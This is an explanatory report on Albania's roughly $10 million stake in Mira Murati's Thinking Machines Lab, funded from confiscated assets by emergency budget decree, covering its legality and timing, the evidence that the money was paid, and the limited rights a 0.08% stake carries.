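# Albania's $10 million stake in Thinking Machines Lab

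## What did Albania do, and who was involved?

In 2025 the government of Albania set aside 1 billion lek, about $10 million, to buy a small stake in Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, an engineer from the Albanian city of Vlorë and a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, had launched the company that February. The Albanian cabinet added the money to the state budget by emergency decree on 29 April 2025, and parliament approved the decree on 5 June. The Ministry of Economy, Culture and Innovation was to pass the money to the Albanian Investment Corporation, a state-owned company, which would invest it on the government's behalf. Thinking Machines Lab was then making its first large sale of shares to outside investors, which closed in July 2025 and raised $2 billion. Albania's $10 million would be 0.5% of that total.

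- 15 April 2025: Prime Minister Edi Rama announces that Albania will help finance Murati's company.
- 29 April 2025: The cabinet issues the budget decree.
- 11 May 2025: Albania holds a national election.
- 5 June 2025: Parliament approves the decree with 71 votes.
- July 2025: Thinking Machines Lab closes its $2 billion seed round at a valuation of $12 billion.
- 15 July 2026: The company releases its first AI model, Inkling.

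The purchase dates from 2025. Some later accounts wrongly date it to July 2026, confusing it with the release of the model Inkling and with a newsletter of 17 July 2026 that retold the Albanian story. News of the completed funding round had also come out in mid-July 2025, which probably added to the confusion. In Këshilli i Ministrave's *Akt Normativ Nr. 3, datë 29.4.2025* (2025), the cabinet assigned 1,000 million lek to the Albanian Investment Corporation for the government's participation in "Thinking Machines Lab". The finance ministry's monthly bulletin for June, Ministria e Financave's *Buletini Mujor* (2025), records parliament's approval on 5 June, and A2 CNN's *With 71 votes, the Albanian Parliament approves changes to the 2025 budget* (2025) reported the vote the same afternoon. Six days later the cabinet amended the budget again in a new decree, which kept the clause about the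 company (Këshilli i Ministrave, 2025). These acts authorise a payment but do not show when, or whether, the money left Albania.

Rama said the investment was his idea. In his announcement, quoted in *Albania to Finance Mira Murati’s OpenAI Rival With $10 Million* on the Albanian news site Atlantiku, he said he had asked Murati whether Albania could join, and "She said absolutely." The Recursive's *Albanian Government Invests in AI Startup Led by Former OpenAI CTO* also reports that Rama made the proposal to Murati personally. The economy ministry then asked for the money, Finance Minister Petrit Malaj proposed the budget change and defended it in parliament, and Deputy Prime Minister Belinda Balluku signed the decree.

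The decree names Thinking Machines Lab correctly, but some Albanian coverage calls it "Machine Thinking Lab". Malaj used both names in a speech to a parliamentary committee on 3 June, which A2 CNN printed in full in *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act* (2025), and The Recursive repeated the inverted name. Ten days after the speech, A2 CNN's *The state budget changes again* (2025) called the company "Thunking Machine Lab".

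### Mira Murati

Murati was born on 16 December 1988 and spent her first years in Vlorë, at the very end of Albania's communist dictatorship. Her parents taught literature in high schools, but she preferred mathematics and competed in school olympiads. "When I was a kid, I just gravitated toward math," she said, as quoted in VnExpress' *Meet Mira Murati, former OpenAI exec behind a $12B startup*. According to the fullest account of her career, Smith's (2025) Fortune profile *Meet Mira Murati, the 36-year-old tech prodigy who shot to fame*, she left Albania at 16 to attend Pearson College on Vancouver Island, Canada. She had a scholarship from United World Colleges, a programme that brings together students from more than 80 countries.

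She probably arrived at Pearson in 2005, although Smith and VnExpress both give that as the year she graduated. Graduating in 2007 would fit much better with the rest of her life, since she turned 16 in December 2004, the International Baccalaureate she took there is normally a two-year course, and she finished her first university degree in 2011.

Murati studied in the United States on a dual-degree programme, earning a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Colby College in 2011 and another in mechanical engineering from Dartmouth College in 2012. She spent a summer as an analyst at Goldman Sachs in Tokyo and worked briefly at Zodiac Aerospace. In 2013 she joined the carmaker Tesla, where she was a senior product manager on the Model X, an electric SUV. In 2016 she moved to Leap Motion, an augmented-reality start-up, as vice president of product and engineering.

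OpenAI hired Mira Murati in June 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. She became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020 and chief technology officer in 2022. As chief technology officer, she led the teams behind ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E, the programming model Codex and the video generator Sora. She was already a senior figure in the industry when most people first heard of her, in November 2023. On a Friday that month, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made Murati interim chief executive. By the next day, Fortune had published *Mira Murati is suddenly in charge at OpenAI as interim CEO* (Mollman, 2023), on how she might lead the company. She held the job for three days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear. Shear stepped aside when Altman came back, and Murati returned to being chief technology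 officer.

Murati announced her departure from OpenAI in September 2024, saying that she wanted to do "my own exploration". *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025), a Fortune newsletter from July 2025, puts her departure "earlier this year", but the resignation note Murati published confirms the 2024 date.

None of these jobs was in Albania, and her public dealings with the country's government began only after ChatGPT's launch. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama recalled contacting her the day after the launch, which would be 1 December 2022. He had never heard her name before. He asked whether she would help Albania join the European Union faster, and she laughed, thinking he was joking. Another official speech, in MIA's *Albania Making Rapid Progress in Modernizing Public Administration Through Artificial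 Intelligence (AI)*, calls it a "stroke of fate" that Murati is Albanian and puts the first contact in the first week after the launch.

The conversation led to an arrangement between Albania and OpenAI. A candidate for EU membership has to bring its laws into line with the whole body of EU law, which runs to many thousands of pages. Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023) reported Rama's announcement in December 2023 that Albania would work with OpenAI to translate EU measures into Albanian, find the changes that each one required in Albanian law, and analyse the effects. The EU's security research institute, EUISS, traces the arrangement to Rama's personal approach to Murati, whom it describes as OpenAI's chief executive at the time, a post she held for only three days. By April 2025, Rama and Murati had known each other for more than two years and had already dealt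 with each other on state business.

The municipality of Vlora, her home town, also honoured her by making her an honorary citizen at a ceremony in the Petro Marko Theatre, according to Atlantiku's *Mira Murati Honored as “Honorary Citizen” of Vlora*. Murati, by then running Thinking Machines Lab, was abroad for work, and her mother accepted the title for her.

### Thinking Machines Lab in spring 2025

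Murati had launched the company publicly in February 2025, two months before Rama's announcement. It was a public benefit corporation, an American legal form for companies that seek profit but also commit to a stated public purpose. Its purpose was to make AI systems that people could more easily understand and adapt to their own needs. Murati had recruited about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Google, the French company Mistral and the chatbot maker Character.AI. The Recursive named Barret Zoph, a former OpenAI vice president of research, and Alex Gartrell, who had led work on server operating systems at Meta, among the founding members.

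Thinking Machines Lab had no product or revenue, as Atlantiku reported at the time. Its first product, a fine-tuning service called Tinker, came out in October 2025. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on one's own data. At first, customers could fine-tune models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

Thinking Machines Lab nonetheless meant to be a frontier lab, a company that trains, or aims to train, some of the most capable AI models in existence. Malaj told the committee that the company would begin by building on open-source models and move over time to models developed entirely in-house, which would handle text, images, sound and interaction together. In spring 2025 this was all still a plan. Hinchliffe wrote that summer that the company was "entering the game late", years behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and therefore needed $2 billion for computing power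 and staff.

Investors could therefore assess only Murati and her staff. Malaj emphasized them in his speech, but he wrongly counted Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, and Alec Radford, a lead researcher on many of OpenAI's core models, as part of the team. Both were outside advisers. Competitors still valued the team highly. A few months later, when the company had about 50 employees, Meta reportedly approached more than a dozen of them with pay packages of $200 million to $1.5 billion over several years, according to Smith.

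### The $2 billion seed round

A seed round is a company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. A new company usually raises a few million dollars this way, but Hinchliffe called Murati's round the largest in the history of venture capital. The valuation is the price the sale implies for the whole company, either before adding the new investors' cash (pre-money) or after (post-money).

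The reported valuation rose from $10 billion to $12 billion because the later figure included the $2 billion of new investment, not because the price had gone up. In April 2025 the press reported that the company was seeking $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation. Malaj told the committee on 3 June that it had secured $1.7 billion of the $2 billion, and he also expected a $10 billion valuation. On 23 June Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited people familiar with the deal, who put the sum at close to $2 billion and the valuation at $10 billion before the investment. In July the company confirmed a valuation of $12 billion.

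Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, led the round, which in practice means it negotiated the main terms. The other participants Smith names are the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the investment firm Accel, the software company ServiceNow, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. Atlantiku's *Albanian-American Mira Murati Raises $2 Billion for Her New AI Startup* has the same list, and Bloomberg Law adds Conviction Partners, another venture firm. Malaj had also told parliament that Sequoia Capital was a backer, but none of these lists include it.

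The published lists of investors do not include Albania, and oddly, even an Albanian outlet left out its own government when it reported on the completed round. This is probably because Albania supplied only half a percent of the money. Investors that small are seldom named in announcements, and the published lists were never complete. But the omission means that the evidence for Albania's part in the round comes from the Albanian side. The company was also reportedly asking each investor for at least $50 million, five times Albania's sum. If that minimum was real, Murati must have made an exception for her native country, which would fit Rama's story of a personal request and an immediate yes.

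At the July valuation $10 million buys about 0.08% of the company, in which Murati herself kept the deciding vote on the board.

### The Albanian Investment Corporation

The Albanian Investment Corporation (KISH in Albanian, AIC in English), which was to make the investment, is a joint-stock company. According to its entry in the country's commercial register, Regjistri Tregtar's *Ekstrakt historik i regjistrit tregtar*, it was founded on 15 July 2020 and the Ministry of Economy, Culture and Innovation owns all 100 of its shares. Elira Kokona became the corporation's administrator in October 2023.

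The corporation's usual work is development within Albania. Its registered purpose is to promote economic growth through national, regional and local investment projects with commercial potential, and to put state property to efficient use. It can invest the state's money or bring in private capital, advise public bodies on designing and structuring projects, finance companies set up for a single project, and develop special zones for technology businesses. A minority stake in a young American software company is an unusual investment for it. The stake may still have been within the rules, because the corporation's power to invest is general and the cabinet can authorise it to take on other functions.

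The sum was also large for the corporation. The state had started it with 198 million lek of capital, raised that to about 2.2 billion in December 2021, and brought it to 4.3 billion with an increase registered in January 2023. The 1 billion lek for Thinking Machines Lab, a company without a product, equals nearly a quarter of that capital.

Malaj told the committee that the corporation had "a strategic focus on the information technology sector", but the register doesn't support a claim that strong. He said the corporation would act as an agent in the deal. It would transfer the money, make the investment, monitor it and report on it in exchange for a portion of any return.

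## Where did the money come from, and how was it approved?

The money came from the sale of property that Albanian courts had confiscated from criminals. The cabinet added it to the 2025 budget by emergency decree twelve days before a national election, and parliament approved the decree 37 days later. The April decree allowed 1 billion lek, but in June the cabinet cut the funding to 867.2 million lek, almost exactly $10 million. The economy ministry reports that it spent this amount during 2025. The report is good evidence that the ministry paid, but it does not prove that the Albanian Investment Corporation received shares in return.

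### From confiscated property to San Francisco

The government planned to move the money in five steps:

1. The state agency known as AAPSK sells confiscated property. The agency also looks after seized property, which still belongs to the suspect while a case is open, but the state owns only what a court has finally confiscated.
2. The proceeds enter the state budget as non-tax revenue.
3. The budget assigns the same sum to the innovation and technology programme of the Ministry of Economy, Culture and Innovation.
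4. The ministry passes the money to the Albanian Investment Corporation as a capital transfer, meaning a grant for investment. The ministry buys no goods or services with it.
5. The Corporation invests the money in Thinking Machines Lab.

The Recursive traced the funds to AAPSK, and Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania to Invest €10 Million in AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* also gives confiscated assets as the source. The tables attached to the April decree are consistent with this. Këshilli i Ministrave (the cabinet) listed 1 billion lek from the disposal of confiscated assets under the state's non-tax revenues, and a transfer of 1 billion lek to the Corporation under capital expenditures.

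This match is only on paper, because the treasury pools its revenue and nobody can trace the proceeds of a particular villa to a particular share. The 1,000 million lek was also a forecast. In October the cabinet revised several other revenue lines, such as expected dividends, which it cut from 300 million lek to 60 million. It left the confiscated-assets line at the same round figure until the end of the year, so the budget tables do not show how much the sales brought in.

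The April decree authorised the investment by adding point 8 to Article 11 of the budget law. As worded, point 8 makes the government the investor and the Corporation only its representative, which fits Malaj's description of the Corporation as an agent. The clause also ties the money to one named company, so the ministry could not have switched to a different start-up without another change in the law.

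### What the decree changed

Normative Act No. 3 has four articles, and point 8 is its only new spending clause. The act raised planned revenue from 757,036 million lek to 758,036 million and planned spending from 825,088 million to 826,088 million. Since both rose by 1,000 million, the deficit stayed at 68,052 million lek. The investment therefore needed no extra borrowing, although the state could have used the extra revenue to borrow less.

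The $10 million was a small part of the budget, about 0.12% of planned public spending. It equaled about 0.04% of gross domestic product, or roughly 420 lek (less than $5) for each of Albania's 2.4 million residents.

The stake was very large by the standards of Albania's innovation policy. The ministry's programme for innovation and technology had started the year with 349.4 million lek. The decree raised this to 1,349.4 million, of which the government planned to spend 74% on the stake.

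The cabinet then cut the running costs of the rest of the programme, from 299.4 million lek to 246.7 million by December. The main reasons, according to the economy ministry's monitoring report for the year, Ministria e Ekonomisë (2026), were vacant posts at the state innovation agency and purchases the agency had failed to complete. The programme had planned for 75 employees and had 44.

### How parliament approved it

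Article 101 of the Albanian constitution lets the cabinet issue decrees with the force of law, called normative acts, in cases of necessity and urgency. The cabinet may use them only for temporary measures and must send them to parliament immediately. If parliament does not approve a normative act within 45 days, it loses its force retroactively.

Normative Act No. 3 took effect immediately, so the ministry had legal authority to spend the money from the end of April. Parliament had until 13 June to approve the act.

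The case for urgency was that a company can close a funding round whenever it has enough money, and investors who are not ready by then miss it. Malaj said on 3 June that only $300 million of the round was left for all the investors who had not yet committed.

In his speech to parliament's committee that day, as A2 CNN printed it, Malaj cited confirmation by the "relevant structures" of the economy ministry and the Corporation, which he described as responsible for innovation policy. This was a weak safeguard, since the ministry had asked for the money and the Corporation was going to receive it.

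The committee approved the proposal, and the full parliament approved it on 5 June with 71 votes, eight days before the deadline. Parliament has 140 seats, so 71 is the smallest possible majority of all its members. The vote took place in the outgoing parliament, elected in 2021, because the new one that Albanians had elected on 11 May did not meet until September.

### Why reports give different sums

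Atlantiku put the investment at $10 million, The Recursive at €8.8 million and Western Balkans Info Hub at €10 million. The figures differ because they describe two sums, the $10 million Rama announced and the 1 billion lek the cabinet budgeted.

The finance ministry's annual budget report, Ministria e Financave's *Raport mbi zbatimin e buxhetit vjetor, dhe situatën makroekonomike e fiskale* (2026), gives average exchange rates for 2025 of 86.80 lek to the dollar and 97.83 lek to the euro. The two sums convert as follows:

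| Starting sum | In lek | In dollars | In euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion lek | 1,000 million | 11.5 million | 10.2 million |
| $10 million | 868 million | 10 million | 8.9 million |

The Recursive's €8.8 million is therefore very close to the euro value of $10 million, although its article equates the figure with 1 billion lek. Western Balkans Info Hub's €10 million is close to the euro value of 1 billion lek. Daily rates differed somewhat from the yearly average, but a difference of a few percent would not change this explanation.

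Officials loosely equated 1 billion lek with $10 million. At the average exchange rate, the cabinet had set aside about $1.5 million more than it needed. It may have chosen a round number, or wanted a margin in case the dollar rose before the payment.

Six days after parliament's vote, the cabinet removed the surplus by cutting the innovation programme's capital budget from 1,050 million lek to 867.2 million (Këshilli i Ministrave, *Akt normativ nr. 6, datë 11.6.2025*, 2025). The original budget had included 1,000 million for Thinking Machines Lab and 50 million for an online ticketing project, which the government moved to its national IT agency. That left 867.2 million lek for the stake. At a price of $10 million, this implies an exchange rate of 86.72 lek to the dollar, within 0.1% of the year's average. The match is too close to be a coincidence and shows that the real price was $10 million.

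The cabinet did not correct the rest of the law. Point 8 still allowed 1,000 million lek, and the summary table still showed a transfer of that amount to the Corporation, although the programme meant to fund it now had only 867.2 million for all its investments. Total planned spending did not fall, so the 132.8 million lek cut from the stake became available for other purposes. Using the figure in point 8 overstates the cost by about 15%.

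### Did the ministry pay?

The budget acts only authorise spending, but they show that the cabinet never withdrew the money. Këshilli i Ministrave's *Akt normativ nr. 10, datë 8.10.2025* (2025) amended the budget again and moved the innovation programme to a new Ministry of Economy and Innovation. Këshilli i Ministrave's *Akt normativ nr. 11, datë 19.12.2025* (2025) amended the budget once more. Neither decree changed the 867.2 million lek.

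| Decree (2025) | Innovation programme: investment | Innovation programme: total | Transfer to the Corporation in the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3, 29 April | 1,050.0 | 1,349.4 | 1,000 |
| No. 6, 11 June | 867.2 | 1,163.6 | 1,000 |
| No. 10, 8 October | 867.2 | 1,163.6 | 1,000 |
| No. 11, 19 December | 867.2 | 1,113.9 | 1,000 |

*All figures in millions of lek.*

The December decree is the strongest evidence, because the cabinet used it to take back money that ministries would not spend. For instance, it cut domestic investment in vocational schools from 793.6 million lek to 213.6 million, largely because some of the building projects still lacked permits. It also directed any money left unspent at the end of the year to an account for pensioners. If the 867.2 million lek in the innovation programme had still been unused, the cabinet would have had an obvious reason to take it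 back.

The monitoring report from the economy ministry (Ministria e Ekonomisë) provides stronger evidence. According to the report, the innovation programme used 100% of its investment money and spent 1,111.5 million lek of its final budget of 1,114.0 million, leaving only 2.4 million unspent. Even if all the unspent money came from the investment budget, the ministry spent at least 864.8 million lek of the 867.2 million. This item made up about 40% of everything the ministry invested that year.

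However, the report gives a strange account of what the money was for. It describes "MachineLab" as a project to create and equip a modern laboratory where people would develop technical skills, carry out applied research and test new technology, especially in artificial intelligence and automation. It adds that the extra money would speed up the project and secure up-to-date equipment. The passage does not mention shares or an American company. The ministry also listed the money under tangible capital, the heading it used for things like vehicles and computers, although the April decree had called for a capital transfer.

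The ministry probably did not spend the money on a laboratory in Albania. Its own table traces the funding to the 1 billion lek that Normative Act No. 3 added, and the law allowed the ministry to use that fund only for Thinking Machines Lab. The amount is almost exactly $10 million, which would be an odd coincidence if the money were for laboratory equipment. The cabinet's plans for 2026 and 2027 also give the innovation programme no investment money, and a new national laboratory would probably have needed some. Most likely, an official who knew little more than a garbled version of the company's name assumed that "MachineLab" was a laboratory and described it as one.

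The mistake still matters because this was by far the largest item in the programme. Anyone who read the ministry's public account without knowing about the April decree would conclude that Albania had built an AI laboratory rather than bought a stake in one.

The date of the payment is also uncertain. In June the cabinet set the budget at the exact lek value of $10 million, with no margin for exchange rate changes. This suggests the ministry either had already paid by 11 June or was about to pay a fixed amount in lek. Either would fit a funding round that closed in July.

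The monitoring report covers the ministry's spending, the fourth of the five steps. Proof of the last step, the purchase itself, would have to come from the Corporation or Thinking Machines Lab. The Corporation's 2025 accounts, which an outside auditor has to check, should list either the shares or the cash. The accounting firm Mazars is the Corporation's auditor until December 2026, according to a company register extract on Open Corporates (2024). A signed share agreement would also prove the purchase, but none of the budget documents contains one. It is reasonable to believe that Albania bought the stake, though the public evidence is indirect.

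### Was there a good reason to use a decree?

Under the constitution's ordinary procedure for changing the budget, parliament passes an amendment before the government spends the money. Article 101 is an exception for urgent and temporary measures. Buying shares in a private start-up is hardly temporary, since the owner may be unable to sell them for years. It is also difficult to undo. If the ministry had paid in May and parliament had rejected the decree in June, the payment would have lost its legal basis, but Thinking Machines Lab would have had no obvious duty to return the money.

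The government's best reply is that the funding round could not be held open for parliament, which was in the middle of an election campaign. A decree let the government make a firm commitment immediately. It could also argue that this was normal practice, since the cabinet amended the 2025 budget by decree at least four times, citing Article 101 each time. But claiming an urgent need four times in under eight months also suggests that the government treats the emergency procedure as a routine way of managing its budget.

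The dates also weaken the claim of urgency. Parliament voted on 5 June, and on 23 June the press was still reporting that the company had raised "close to" $2 billion. Albania would probably still have been in time if parliament had passed an ordinary law on the day it approved the decree. The decree was necessary only if Thinking Machines Lab wanted a binding commitment or the money before June. The government may have faced such a deadline, but the size of the round and its closing date do not show that it did. The procedure was probably lawful once parliament had approved it, but the argument for using it was weak.

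### Did the timing break election rules?

In the four months before an election, Albania's Electoral Code forbids the government to propose or adopt measures that benefit particular groups, such as higher wages or pensions, tax cuts or amnesties, with an exception for natural disasters. The code also forbids officials to use public resources to support a party or candidate.

The cabinet issued the decree well within the four months. But on a plain reading, the ban on benefits does not cover the investment, because it gave no money to voters and its direct beneficiary was a company in San Francisco.

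Rama gained a political advantage by announcing the investment on 15 April, 26 days before the election, because he could campaign as a partner of the best-known Albanian in the technology industry. Parliament examined the plan only after the election, and voters didn't hear the official justification until three weeks after the campaign.

On the other hand, the government did not choose when Murati would raise money. The press was reporting on the $2 billion round in April, and an investor who waited until after the election would have had much less time to join it. The timing helped Rama, but the fundraising schedule is a believable explanation for it.

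### Could the state use confiscated assets for this?

Confiscated property is a sensitive source of money because Albanian law links it to repairing the harm crime has done. The 2009 anti-mafia law provides for a special fund that draws on such property to support crime prevention, the justice system and victims. Public bodies and charities can also take over confiscated buildings for social projects. Critics can fairly object that shares in a Californian software company serve none of these purposes.

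The legal reply is that a normative act has the same force as an ordinary law, so the cabinet, and then parliament, could decide how to use this sum through a later, more specific act. The budget also treats the proceeds as general revenue, listing them under "other" non-tax income, while social insurance, health insurance and compensation for former property owners have their own special funds. Whether this fully answers the objection depends on how strictly the anti-mafia legislation reserves the proceeds, a question the April decree does not address.

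The government could easily have found the 867 million lek for the stake without using confiscated assets. According to Ministria e Financave, public spending in 2025 came to 801.7 billion lek, about 30 billion less than the final plan. Revenue also fell short, but the deficit was still only around 47 billion lek, when the budget allowed almost 62 billion. Naming confiscated assets as the source allowed the government to tell the public that criminals, not taxpayers, were paying, although confiscated property belongs to the public as much as tax revenue does. Once the state had spent the proceeds on shares, it could no longer spend them on victims, courts or anything else.

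## What does a 0.08% stake give its owner?

$10 million bought about one in every 1,200 shares of Thinking Machines Lab at the price most investors paid in July 2025. A stake that small gives Albania a claim to a tiny part of the company's value and almost no say in how Murati runs it. Albania's voting power is even smaller than its share of the company, because the founders' shares reportedly carry 100 votes each. Neither the government nor the company has published the terms of Albania's purchase, so its exact rights are unknown, but the terms of the whole round are better known and allow some reasonable guesses.

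### Where the figure comes from

According to McKay's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*, the round valued the company at $12 billion. Albania's $10 million is 0.083% of that post-money valuation. Dividing by the $10 billion pre-money valuation would give 0.1%, which is too high because it ignores the shares sold in the round.

A second calculation gives the same answer. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the terms of the round in Forge's *Thinking Machines Lab stock*. It takes its valuation from the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out a company's classes of shares. The company sold three classes:

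| Class | Price per share | Shares | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series Seed | $283.41 | 6,094,696 | $1.73 billion |
| Series Seed-2 | $283.41 | 877,906 | $248.8 million |
| Series Seed-1 | $27.43 | 872,250 | $23.9 million |

At $283.41 a share, $10 million buys about 35,285 shares. A $12 billion valuation implies about 42.3 million shares in total, so the stake is again 0.083%.

Buyers of the third class of shares paid $27.43 a share, less than a tenth of the main price. Start-ups often give such discounts to investors who put in money before the round in exchange for a promise of a lower price later. At that price, Albania would own about 0.86% of the company, roughly ten times the usual estimate. This is unlikely, because the cabinet budgeted the money at the end of April 2025, when the press was already reporting a $10 billion valuation, and Malaj presented the purchase as part of the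 $2 billion round. But no public document gives the number, class or price of Albania's shares, so 0.08% remains an inference.

The 0.08% figure is from July 2025. Albania's percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares to others, and InfoShqip's *Shqiptarja Mira Murati po ndërton një gjigant të AI* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a new $5 billion round was about to close.

### What the seed investors bought

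The seed investors received preferred shares, while founders and employees normally hold common shares. Preferred shares come with a liquidation preference, which is a right to repayment before common shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company or it closes down.

According to Forge, the preference in this round is "1x" and "non-participating". "1x" means that investors can reclaim the amount they paid, and "non-participating" means that they must choose between this refund and a percentage of the sale price. To get the percentage, they convert their preferred shares into common shares, one for one. All three classes have the same rank, and none carries a fixed dividend, so Albania should not expect regular income.

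The table below illustrates what Albania would receive if it holds preferred shares bought at $283.41, assuming that the company has no debts and has issued no further shares.

| Sale price of the company | Refund | Value if converted | Albania's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $0.8 million | $5 million |
| $6 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $12 billion | $10 million | $10 million | Either |
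| $24 billion | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |

In the first row, the refund is only half of what Albania paid, because the seed investors together have a claim to $2 billion and the buyer paid $1 billion.

This protection is one reason investors accepted such a high price for a company without a product. In *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler of the venture firm Thomvest Ventures said that a company like Microsoft might pay one or two billion dollars just to hire Murati's team, so investors could expect to recover their money in the worst case. They would also have a chance of owning part of the next Google.

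Butler's worst case is optimistic. A $1 billion sale would return only half the money invested, and later investors can negotiate a right to be repaid before the seed investors. A competitor can also hire the engineers one at a time and pay the shareholders nothing. This was a real risk for Thinking Machines, because Meta was already approaching its staff. The preference also usually disappears when a company lists on a stock exchange, because its preferred shares turn into common shares.

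### Which of Albania's rights are unknown?

It is unclear whether Albania owns shares directly. Small investors often join a large funding round through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools their money and appears as a single shareholder. The investors own part of the vehicle, and its manager deals with the start-up.

Investing through a pooled vehicle can be expensive. In December 2025 the broker Gracia Group's listing *Thinking Machines* offered up to $10 million of the company's shares through a vehicle with a 2% management fee and a 20% share of the profit. The seller had not yet acquired the shares. If Albania had invested $10 million on these terms and paid the management fee every year, it would have paid $1 million in fees over five years. If the stake then doubled in value, the manager would take another $2 million. There is no evidence that Albania used a vehicle like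 this, but the budget decree does not rule it out.

The lists of investors do not show whether Albania bought shares directly or through a pool. Forge names 16 "key investors", including Google Ventures, Lightspeed and several small venture firms, but not Albania, which could be missing from such a list in either case. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile for investors, includes the Albanian government among the participants, though that may be based on press coverage of Rama's announcement.

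Even a direct shareholder may learn very little about the company. American start-ups usually promise regular financial reports only to "major investors", those who hold more than a number of shares set by each company. These investors often also have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage. Albania could well fall below the threshold in a round this large, unless Murati agreed to an exception. Without the right to join later rounds, its percentage would shrink each time the company raised money, even if the government wanted to invest more.

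Selling could also be difficult. Forge describes trading in the company's shares as "limited" and warns that a sale on its marketplace may need the company's approval. It also warns that the company may have a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself on the terms an outsider has offered. Malaj seemed to expect Albania to wait for a stock market listing or a takeover, since he mentioned only these two ways to profit.

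### The $50 million minimum

A Business Insider article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation attributed the reported $50 million minimum to two people with knowledge of the deal and noted that the details could change before the round closed. IoT Evolution World's *The $2B Seed Round for Thinking Machines Lab* repeated the figure as a firm requirement.

Nobody has explained how Albania came in below the minimum. There are three plausible explanations:

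- Murati made an exception. This would fit Rama's account of his request to her, though the remarks that Atlantiku quoted do not mention a minimum.
- Albania joined through a pooled vehicle that met the minimum as a whole.
- The company did not apply the minimum strictly. All the buyers of Series Seed-1 shares together paid $23.9 million, less than half of what a single investor supposedly had to commit, although some of them may have bought other shares as well.

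Malaj's speech gives some support to the idea of an exception. As A2 CNN printed it, the government's participation was to be worth "no less than 10 million USD", which sounds like a minimum set for Albania in particular. The ministry's request to the finance ministry might show who set it, but the government has not published that letter.

The exception, if there was one, made little difference to Albania's influence, because even the full $50 million would buy only about 0.42% of the company.

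### The Corporation as agent

The Albanian Investment Corporation was to handle the investment for the government in return for a share of any profit. Malaj did not say how large this share would be. If the Corporation kept 10% of the profit and the stake doubled in value, for example, it would receive $1 million, or about 87 million lek. The money would still belong to the state, since the economy ministry owns the Corporation, but the Corporation could spend it on its own salaries and projects instead of returning it to the budget. Malaj did not mention a share of any losses, so the Corporation may not have to bear any.

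It is also unclear who legally owns the shares. If the Corporation is only an agent, they should belong to the state. But the ministry gave it the money as a capital transfer, and a company normally owns what it buys with its own capital. The difference would matter if the Corporation ran into financial trouble, because its creditors could claim shares it owns but should not be able to claim shares it holds for the government.

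The Corporation had a poor record of managing investments. In April 2025, the month of the budget decree, Albania's state audit office, Kontrolli i Lartë i Shtetit, completed its *Raport përfundimtar i auditimit* (2025), which covers the Corporation's work from October 2019 to June 2024. The auditors gave a qualified opinion, meaning they found serious but not widespread breaches of the rules. The Corporation had no standard method for choosing or managing projects. Its proposals from 2022 to 2024 lacked detailed analysis of risks and profitability, and its supervisory board had no chair from 2020 to 2023.

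The auditors found that the Corporation had lent another company 2 billion lek, more than twice the size of the Thinking Machines Lab stake. The company failed to repay the loan after the agreed year and asked for another year. The auditors recommended that the Corporation recover the loan immediately and stop lending to state-owned companies.

In a harsher analysis republished by Voal, the Albanian business site Ekofin wrote that the Corporation earned almost nothing from its main activity and lost about 51 million lek in 2023. It made a profit in 2024 mostly because of interest on bank deposits. Its one completed project was a technology park that existed mainly as a registered address for companies.

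The audit weakens Malaj's assurance that the Corporation had assessed the expected financial benefit of the Thinking Machines Lab investment. The auditors had just found that the Corporation did not properly analyse the financial benefits of projects in Albania, where it had far more experience. However, neither the audit nor Ekofin's article examines the Thinking Machines Lab investment, and a small minority stake requires less management than a building project because the owner mostly has to wait.

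### How much control does Murati have?

Murati has unusually strong control, even for the founder of a successful start-up. In spring 2025, The Information reported, based on documents shared with potential investors, that her board vote would equal the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. With four other directors holding one vote each, she would have five of the nine votes. She could therefore win any board vote, however many directors the investors appointed.

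The Information also reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as standard shares, according to Garfinkle. Shareholders usually vote on matters such as board elections and mergers, while the board supervises the business and appoints the chief executive. Murati would have the decisive vote on the board, and she and the other founders would probably dominate any shareholder vote.

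Albania's share of the votes depends on how much of the company the founders own, which is not public. Suppose they own 30%, their shares carry 100 votes each, and every other share carries one. For every 100 shares in the company, the founders then have 3,000 votes and everyone else has 70. Albania owns 0.083 of those 100 shares, so it has 0.083 of the 3,070 votes, which is about 0.003%, or roughly one in 37,000.

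Albania's share of the votes depends on how much of the company the founders own. If they owned only 10%, Albania would have about 0.008% of the votes. Even with just 1% of the shares, the founders would still have slightly more than half of all votes.

Preferred shareholders often vote separately on certain changes, such as the creation of shares that rank ahead of theirs. The founders' extra votes would not help them in such a vote. But Albania would own only about 0.45% of the preferred shares, so it could block a change only as part of a much larger group.

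The investors Garfinkle interviewed disagreed about Murati's control. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called the board vote "a governance innovation" because it prevents investors from gradually taking over the board as they acquire seats in later rounds. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that it defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors have no real role in decisions such as when to sell the company. Okike's objection matters more for Albania. A small shareholder can't supervise the chief executive itself and normally relies on the directors whom larger investors appoint, but at Thinking Machines those directors can only advise.

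These terms come from documents that circulated before the round closed, so the final version may be different. The company declined to comment on the terms. Garfinkle also points out that later investors can demand more ordinary rules if a company performs badly. Still, the reports had been public for a month when Malaj defended the investment on 3 June. In his speech, he discussed Murati's talent and the possible profits in detail but did not mention her control over the company.

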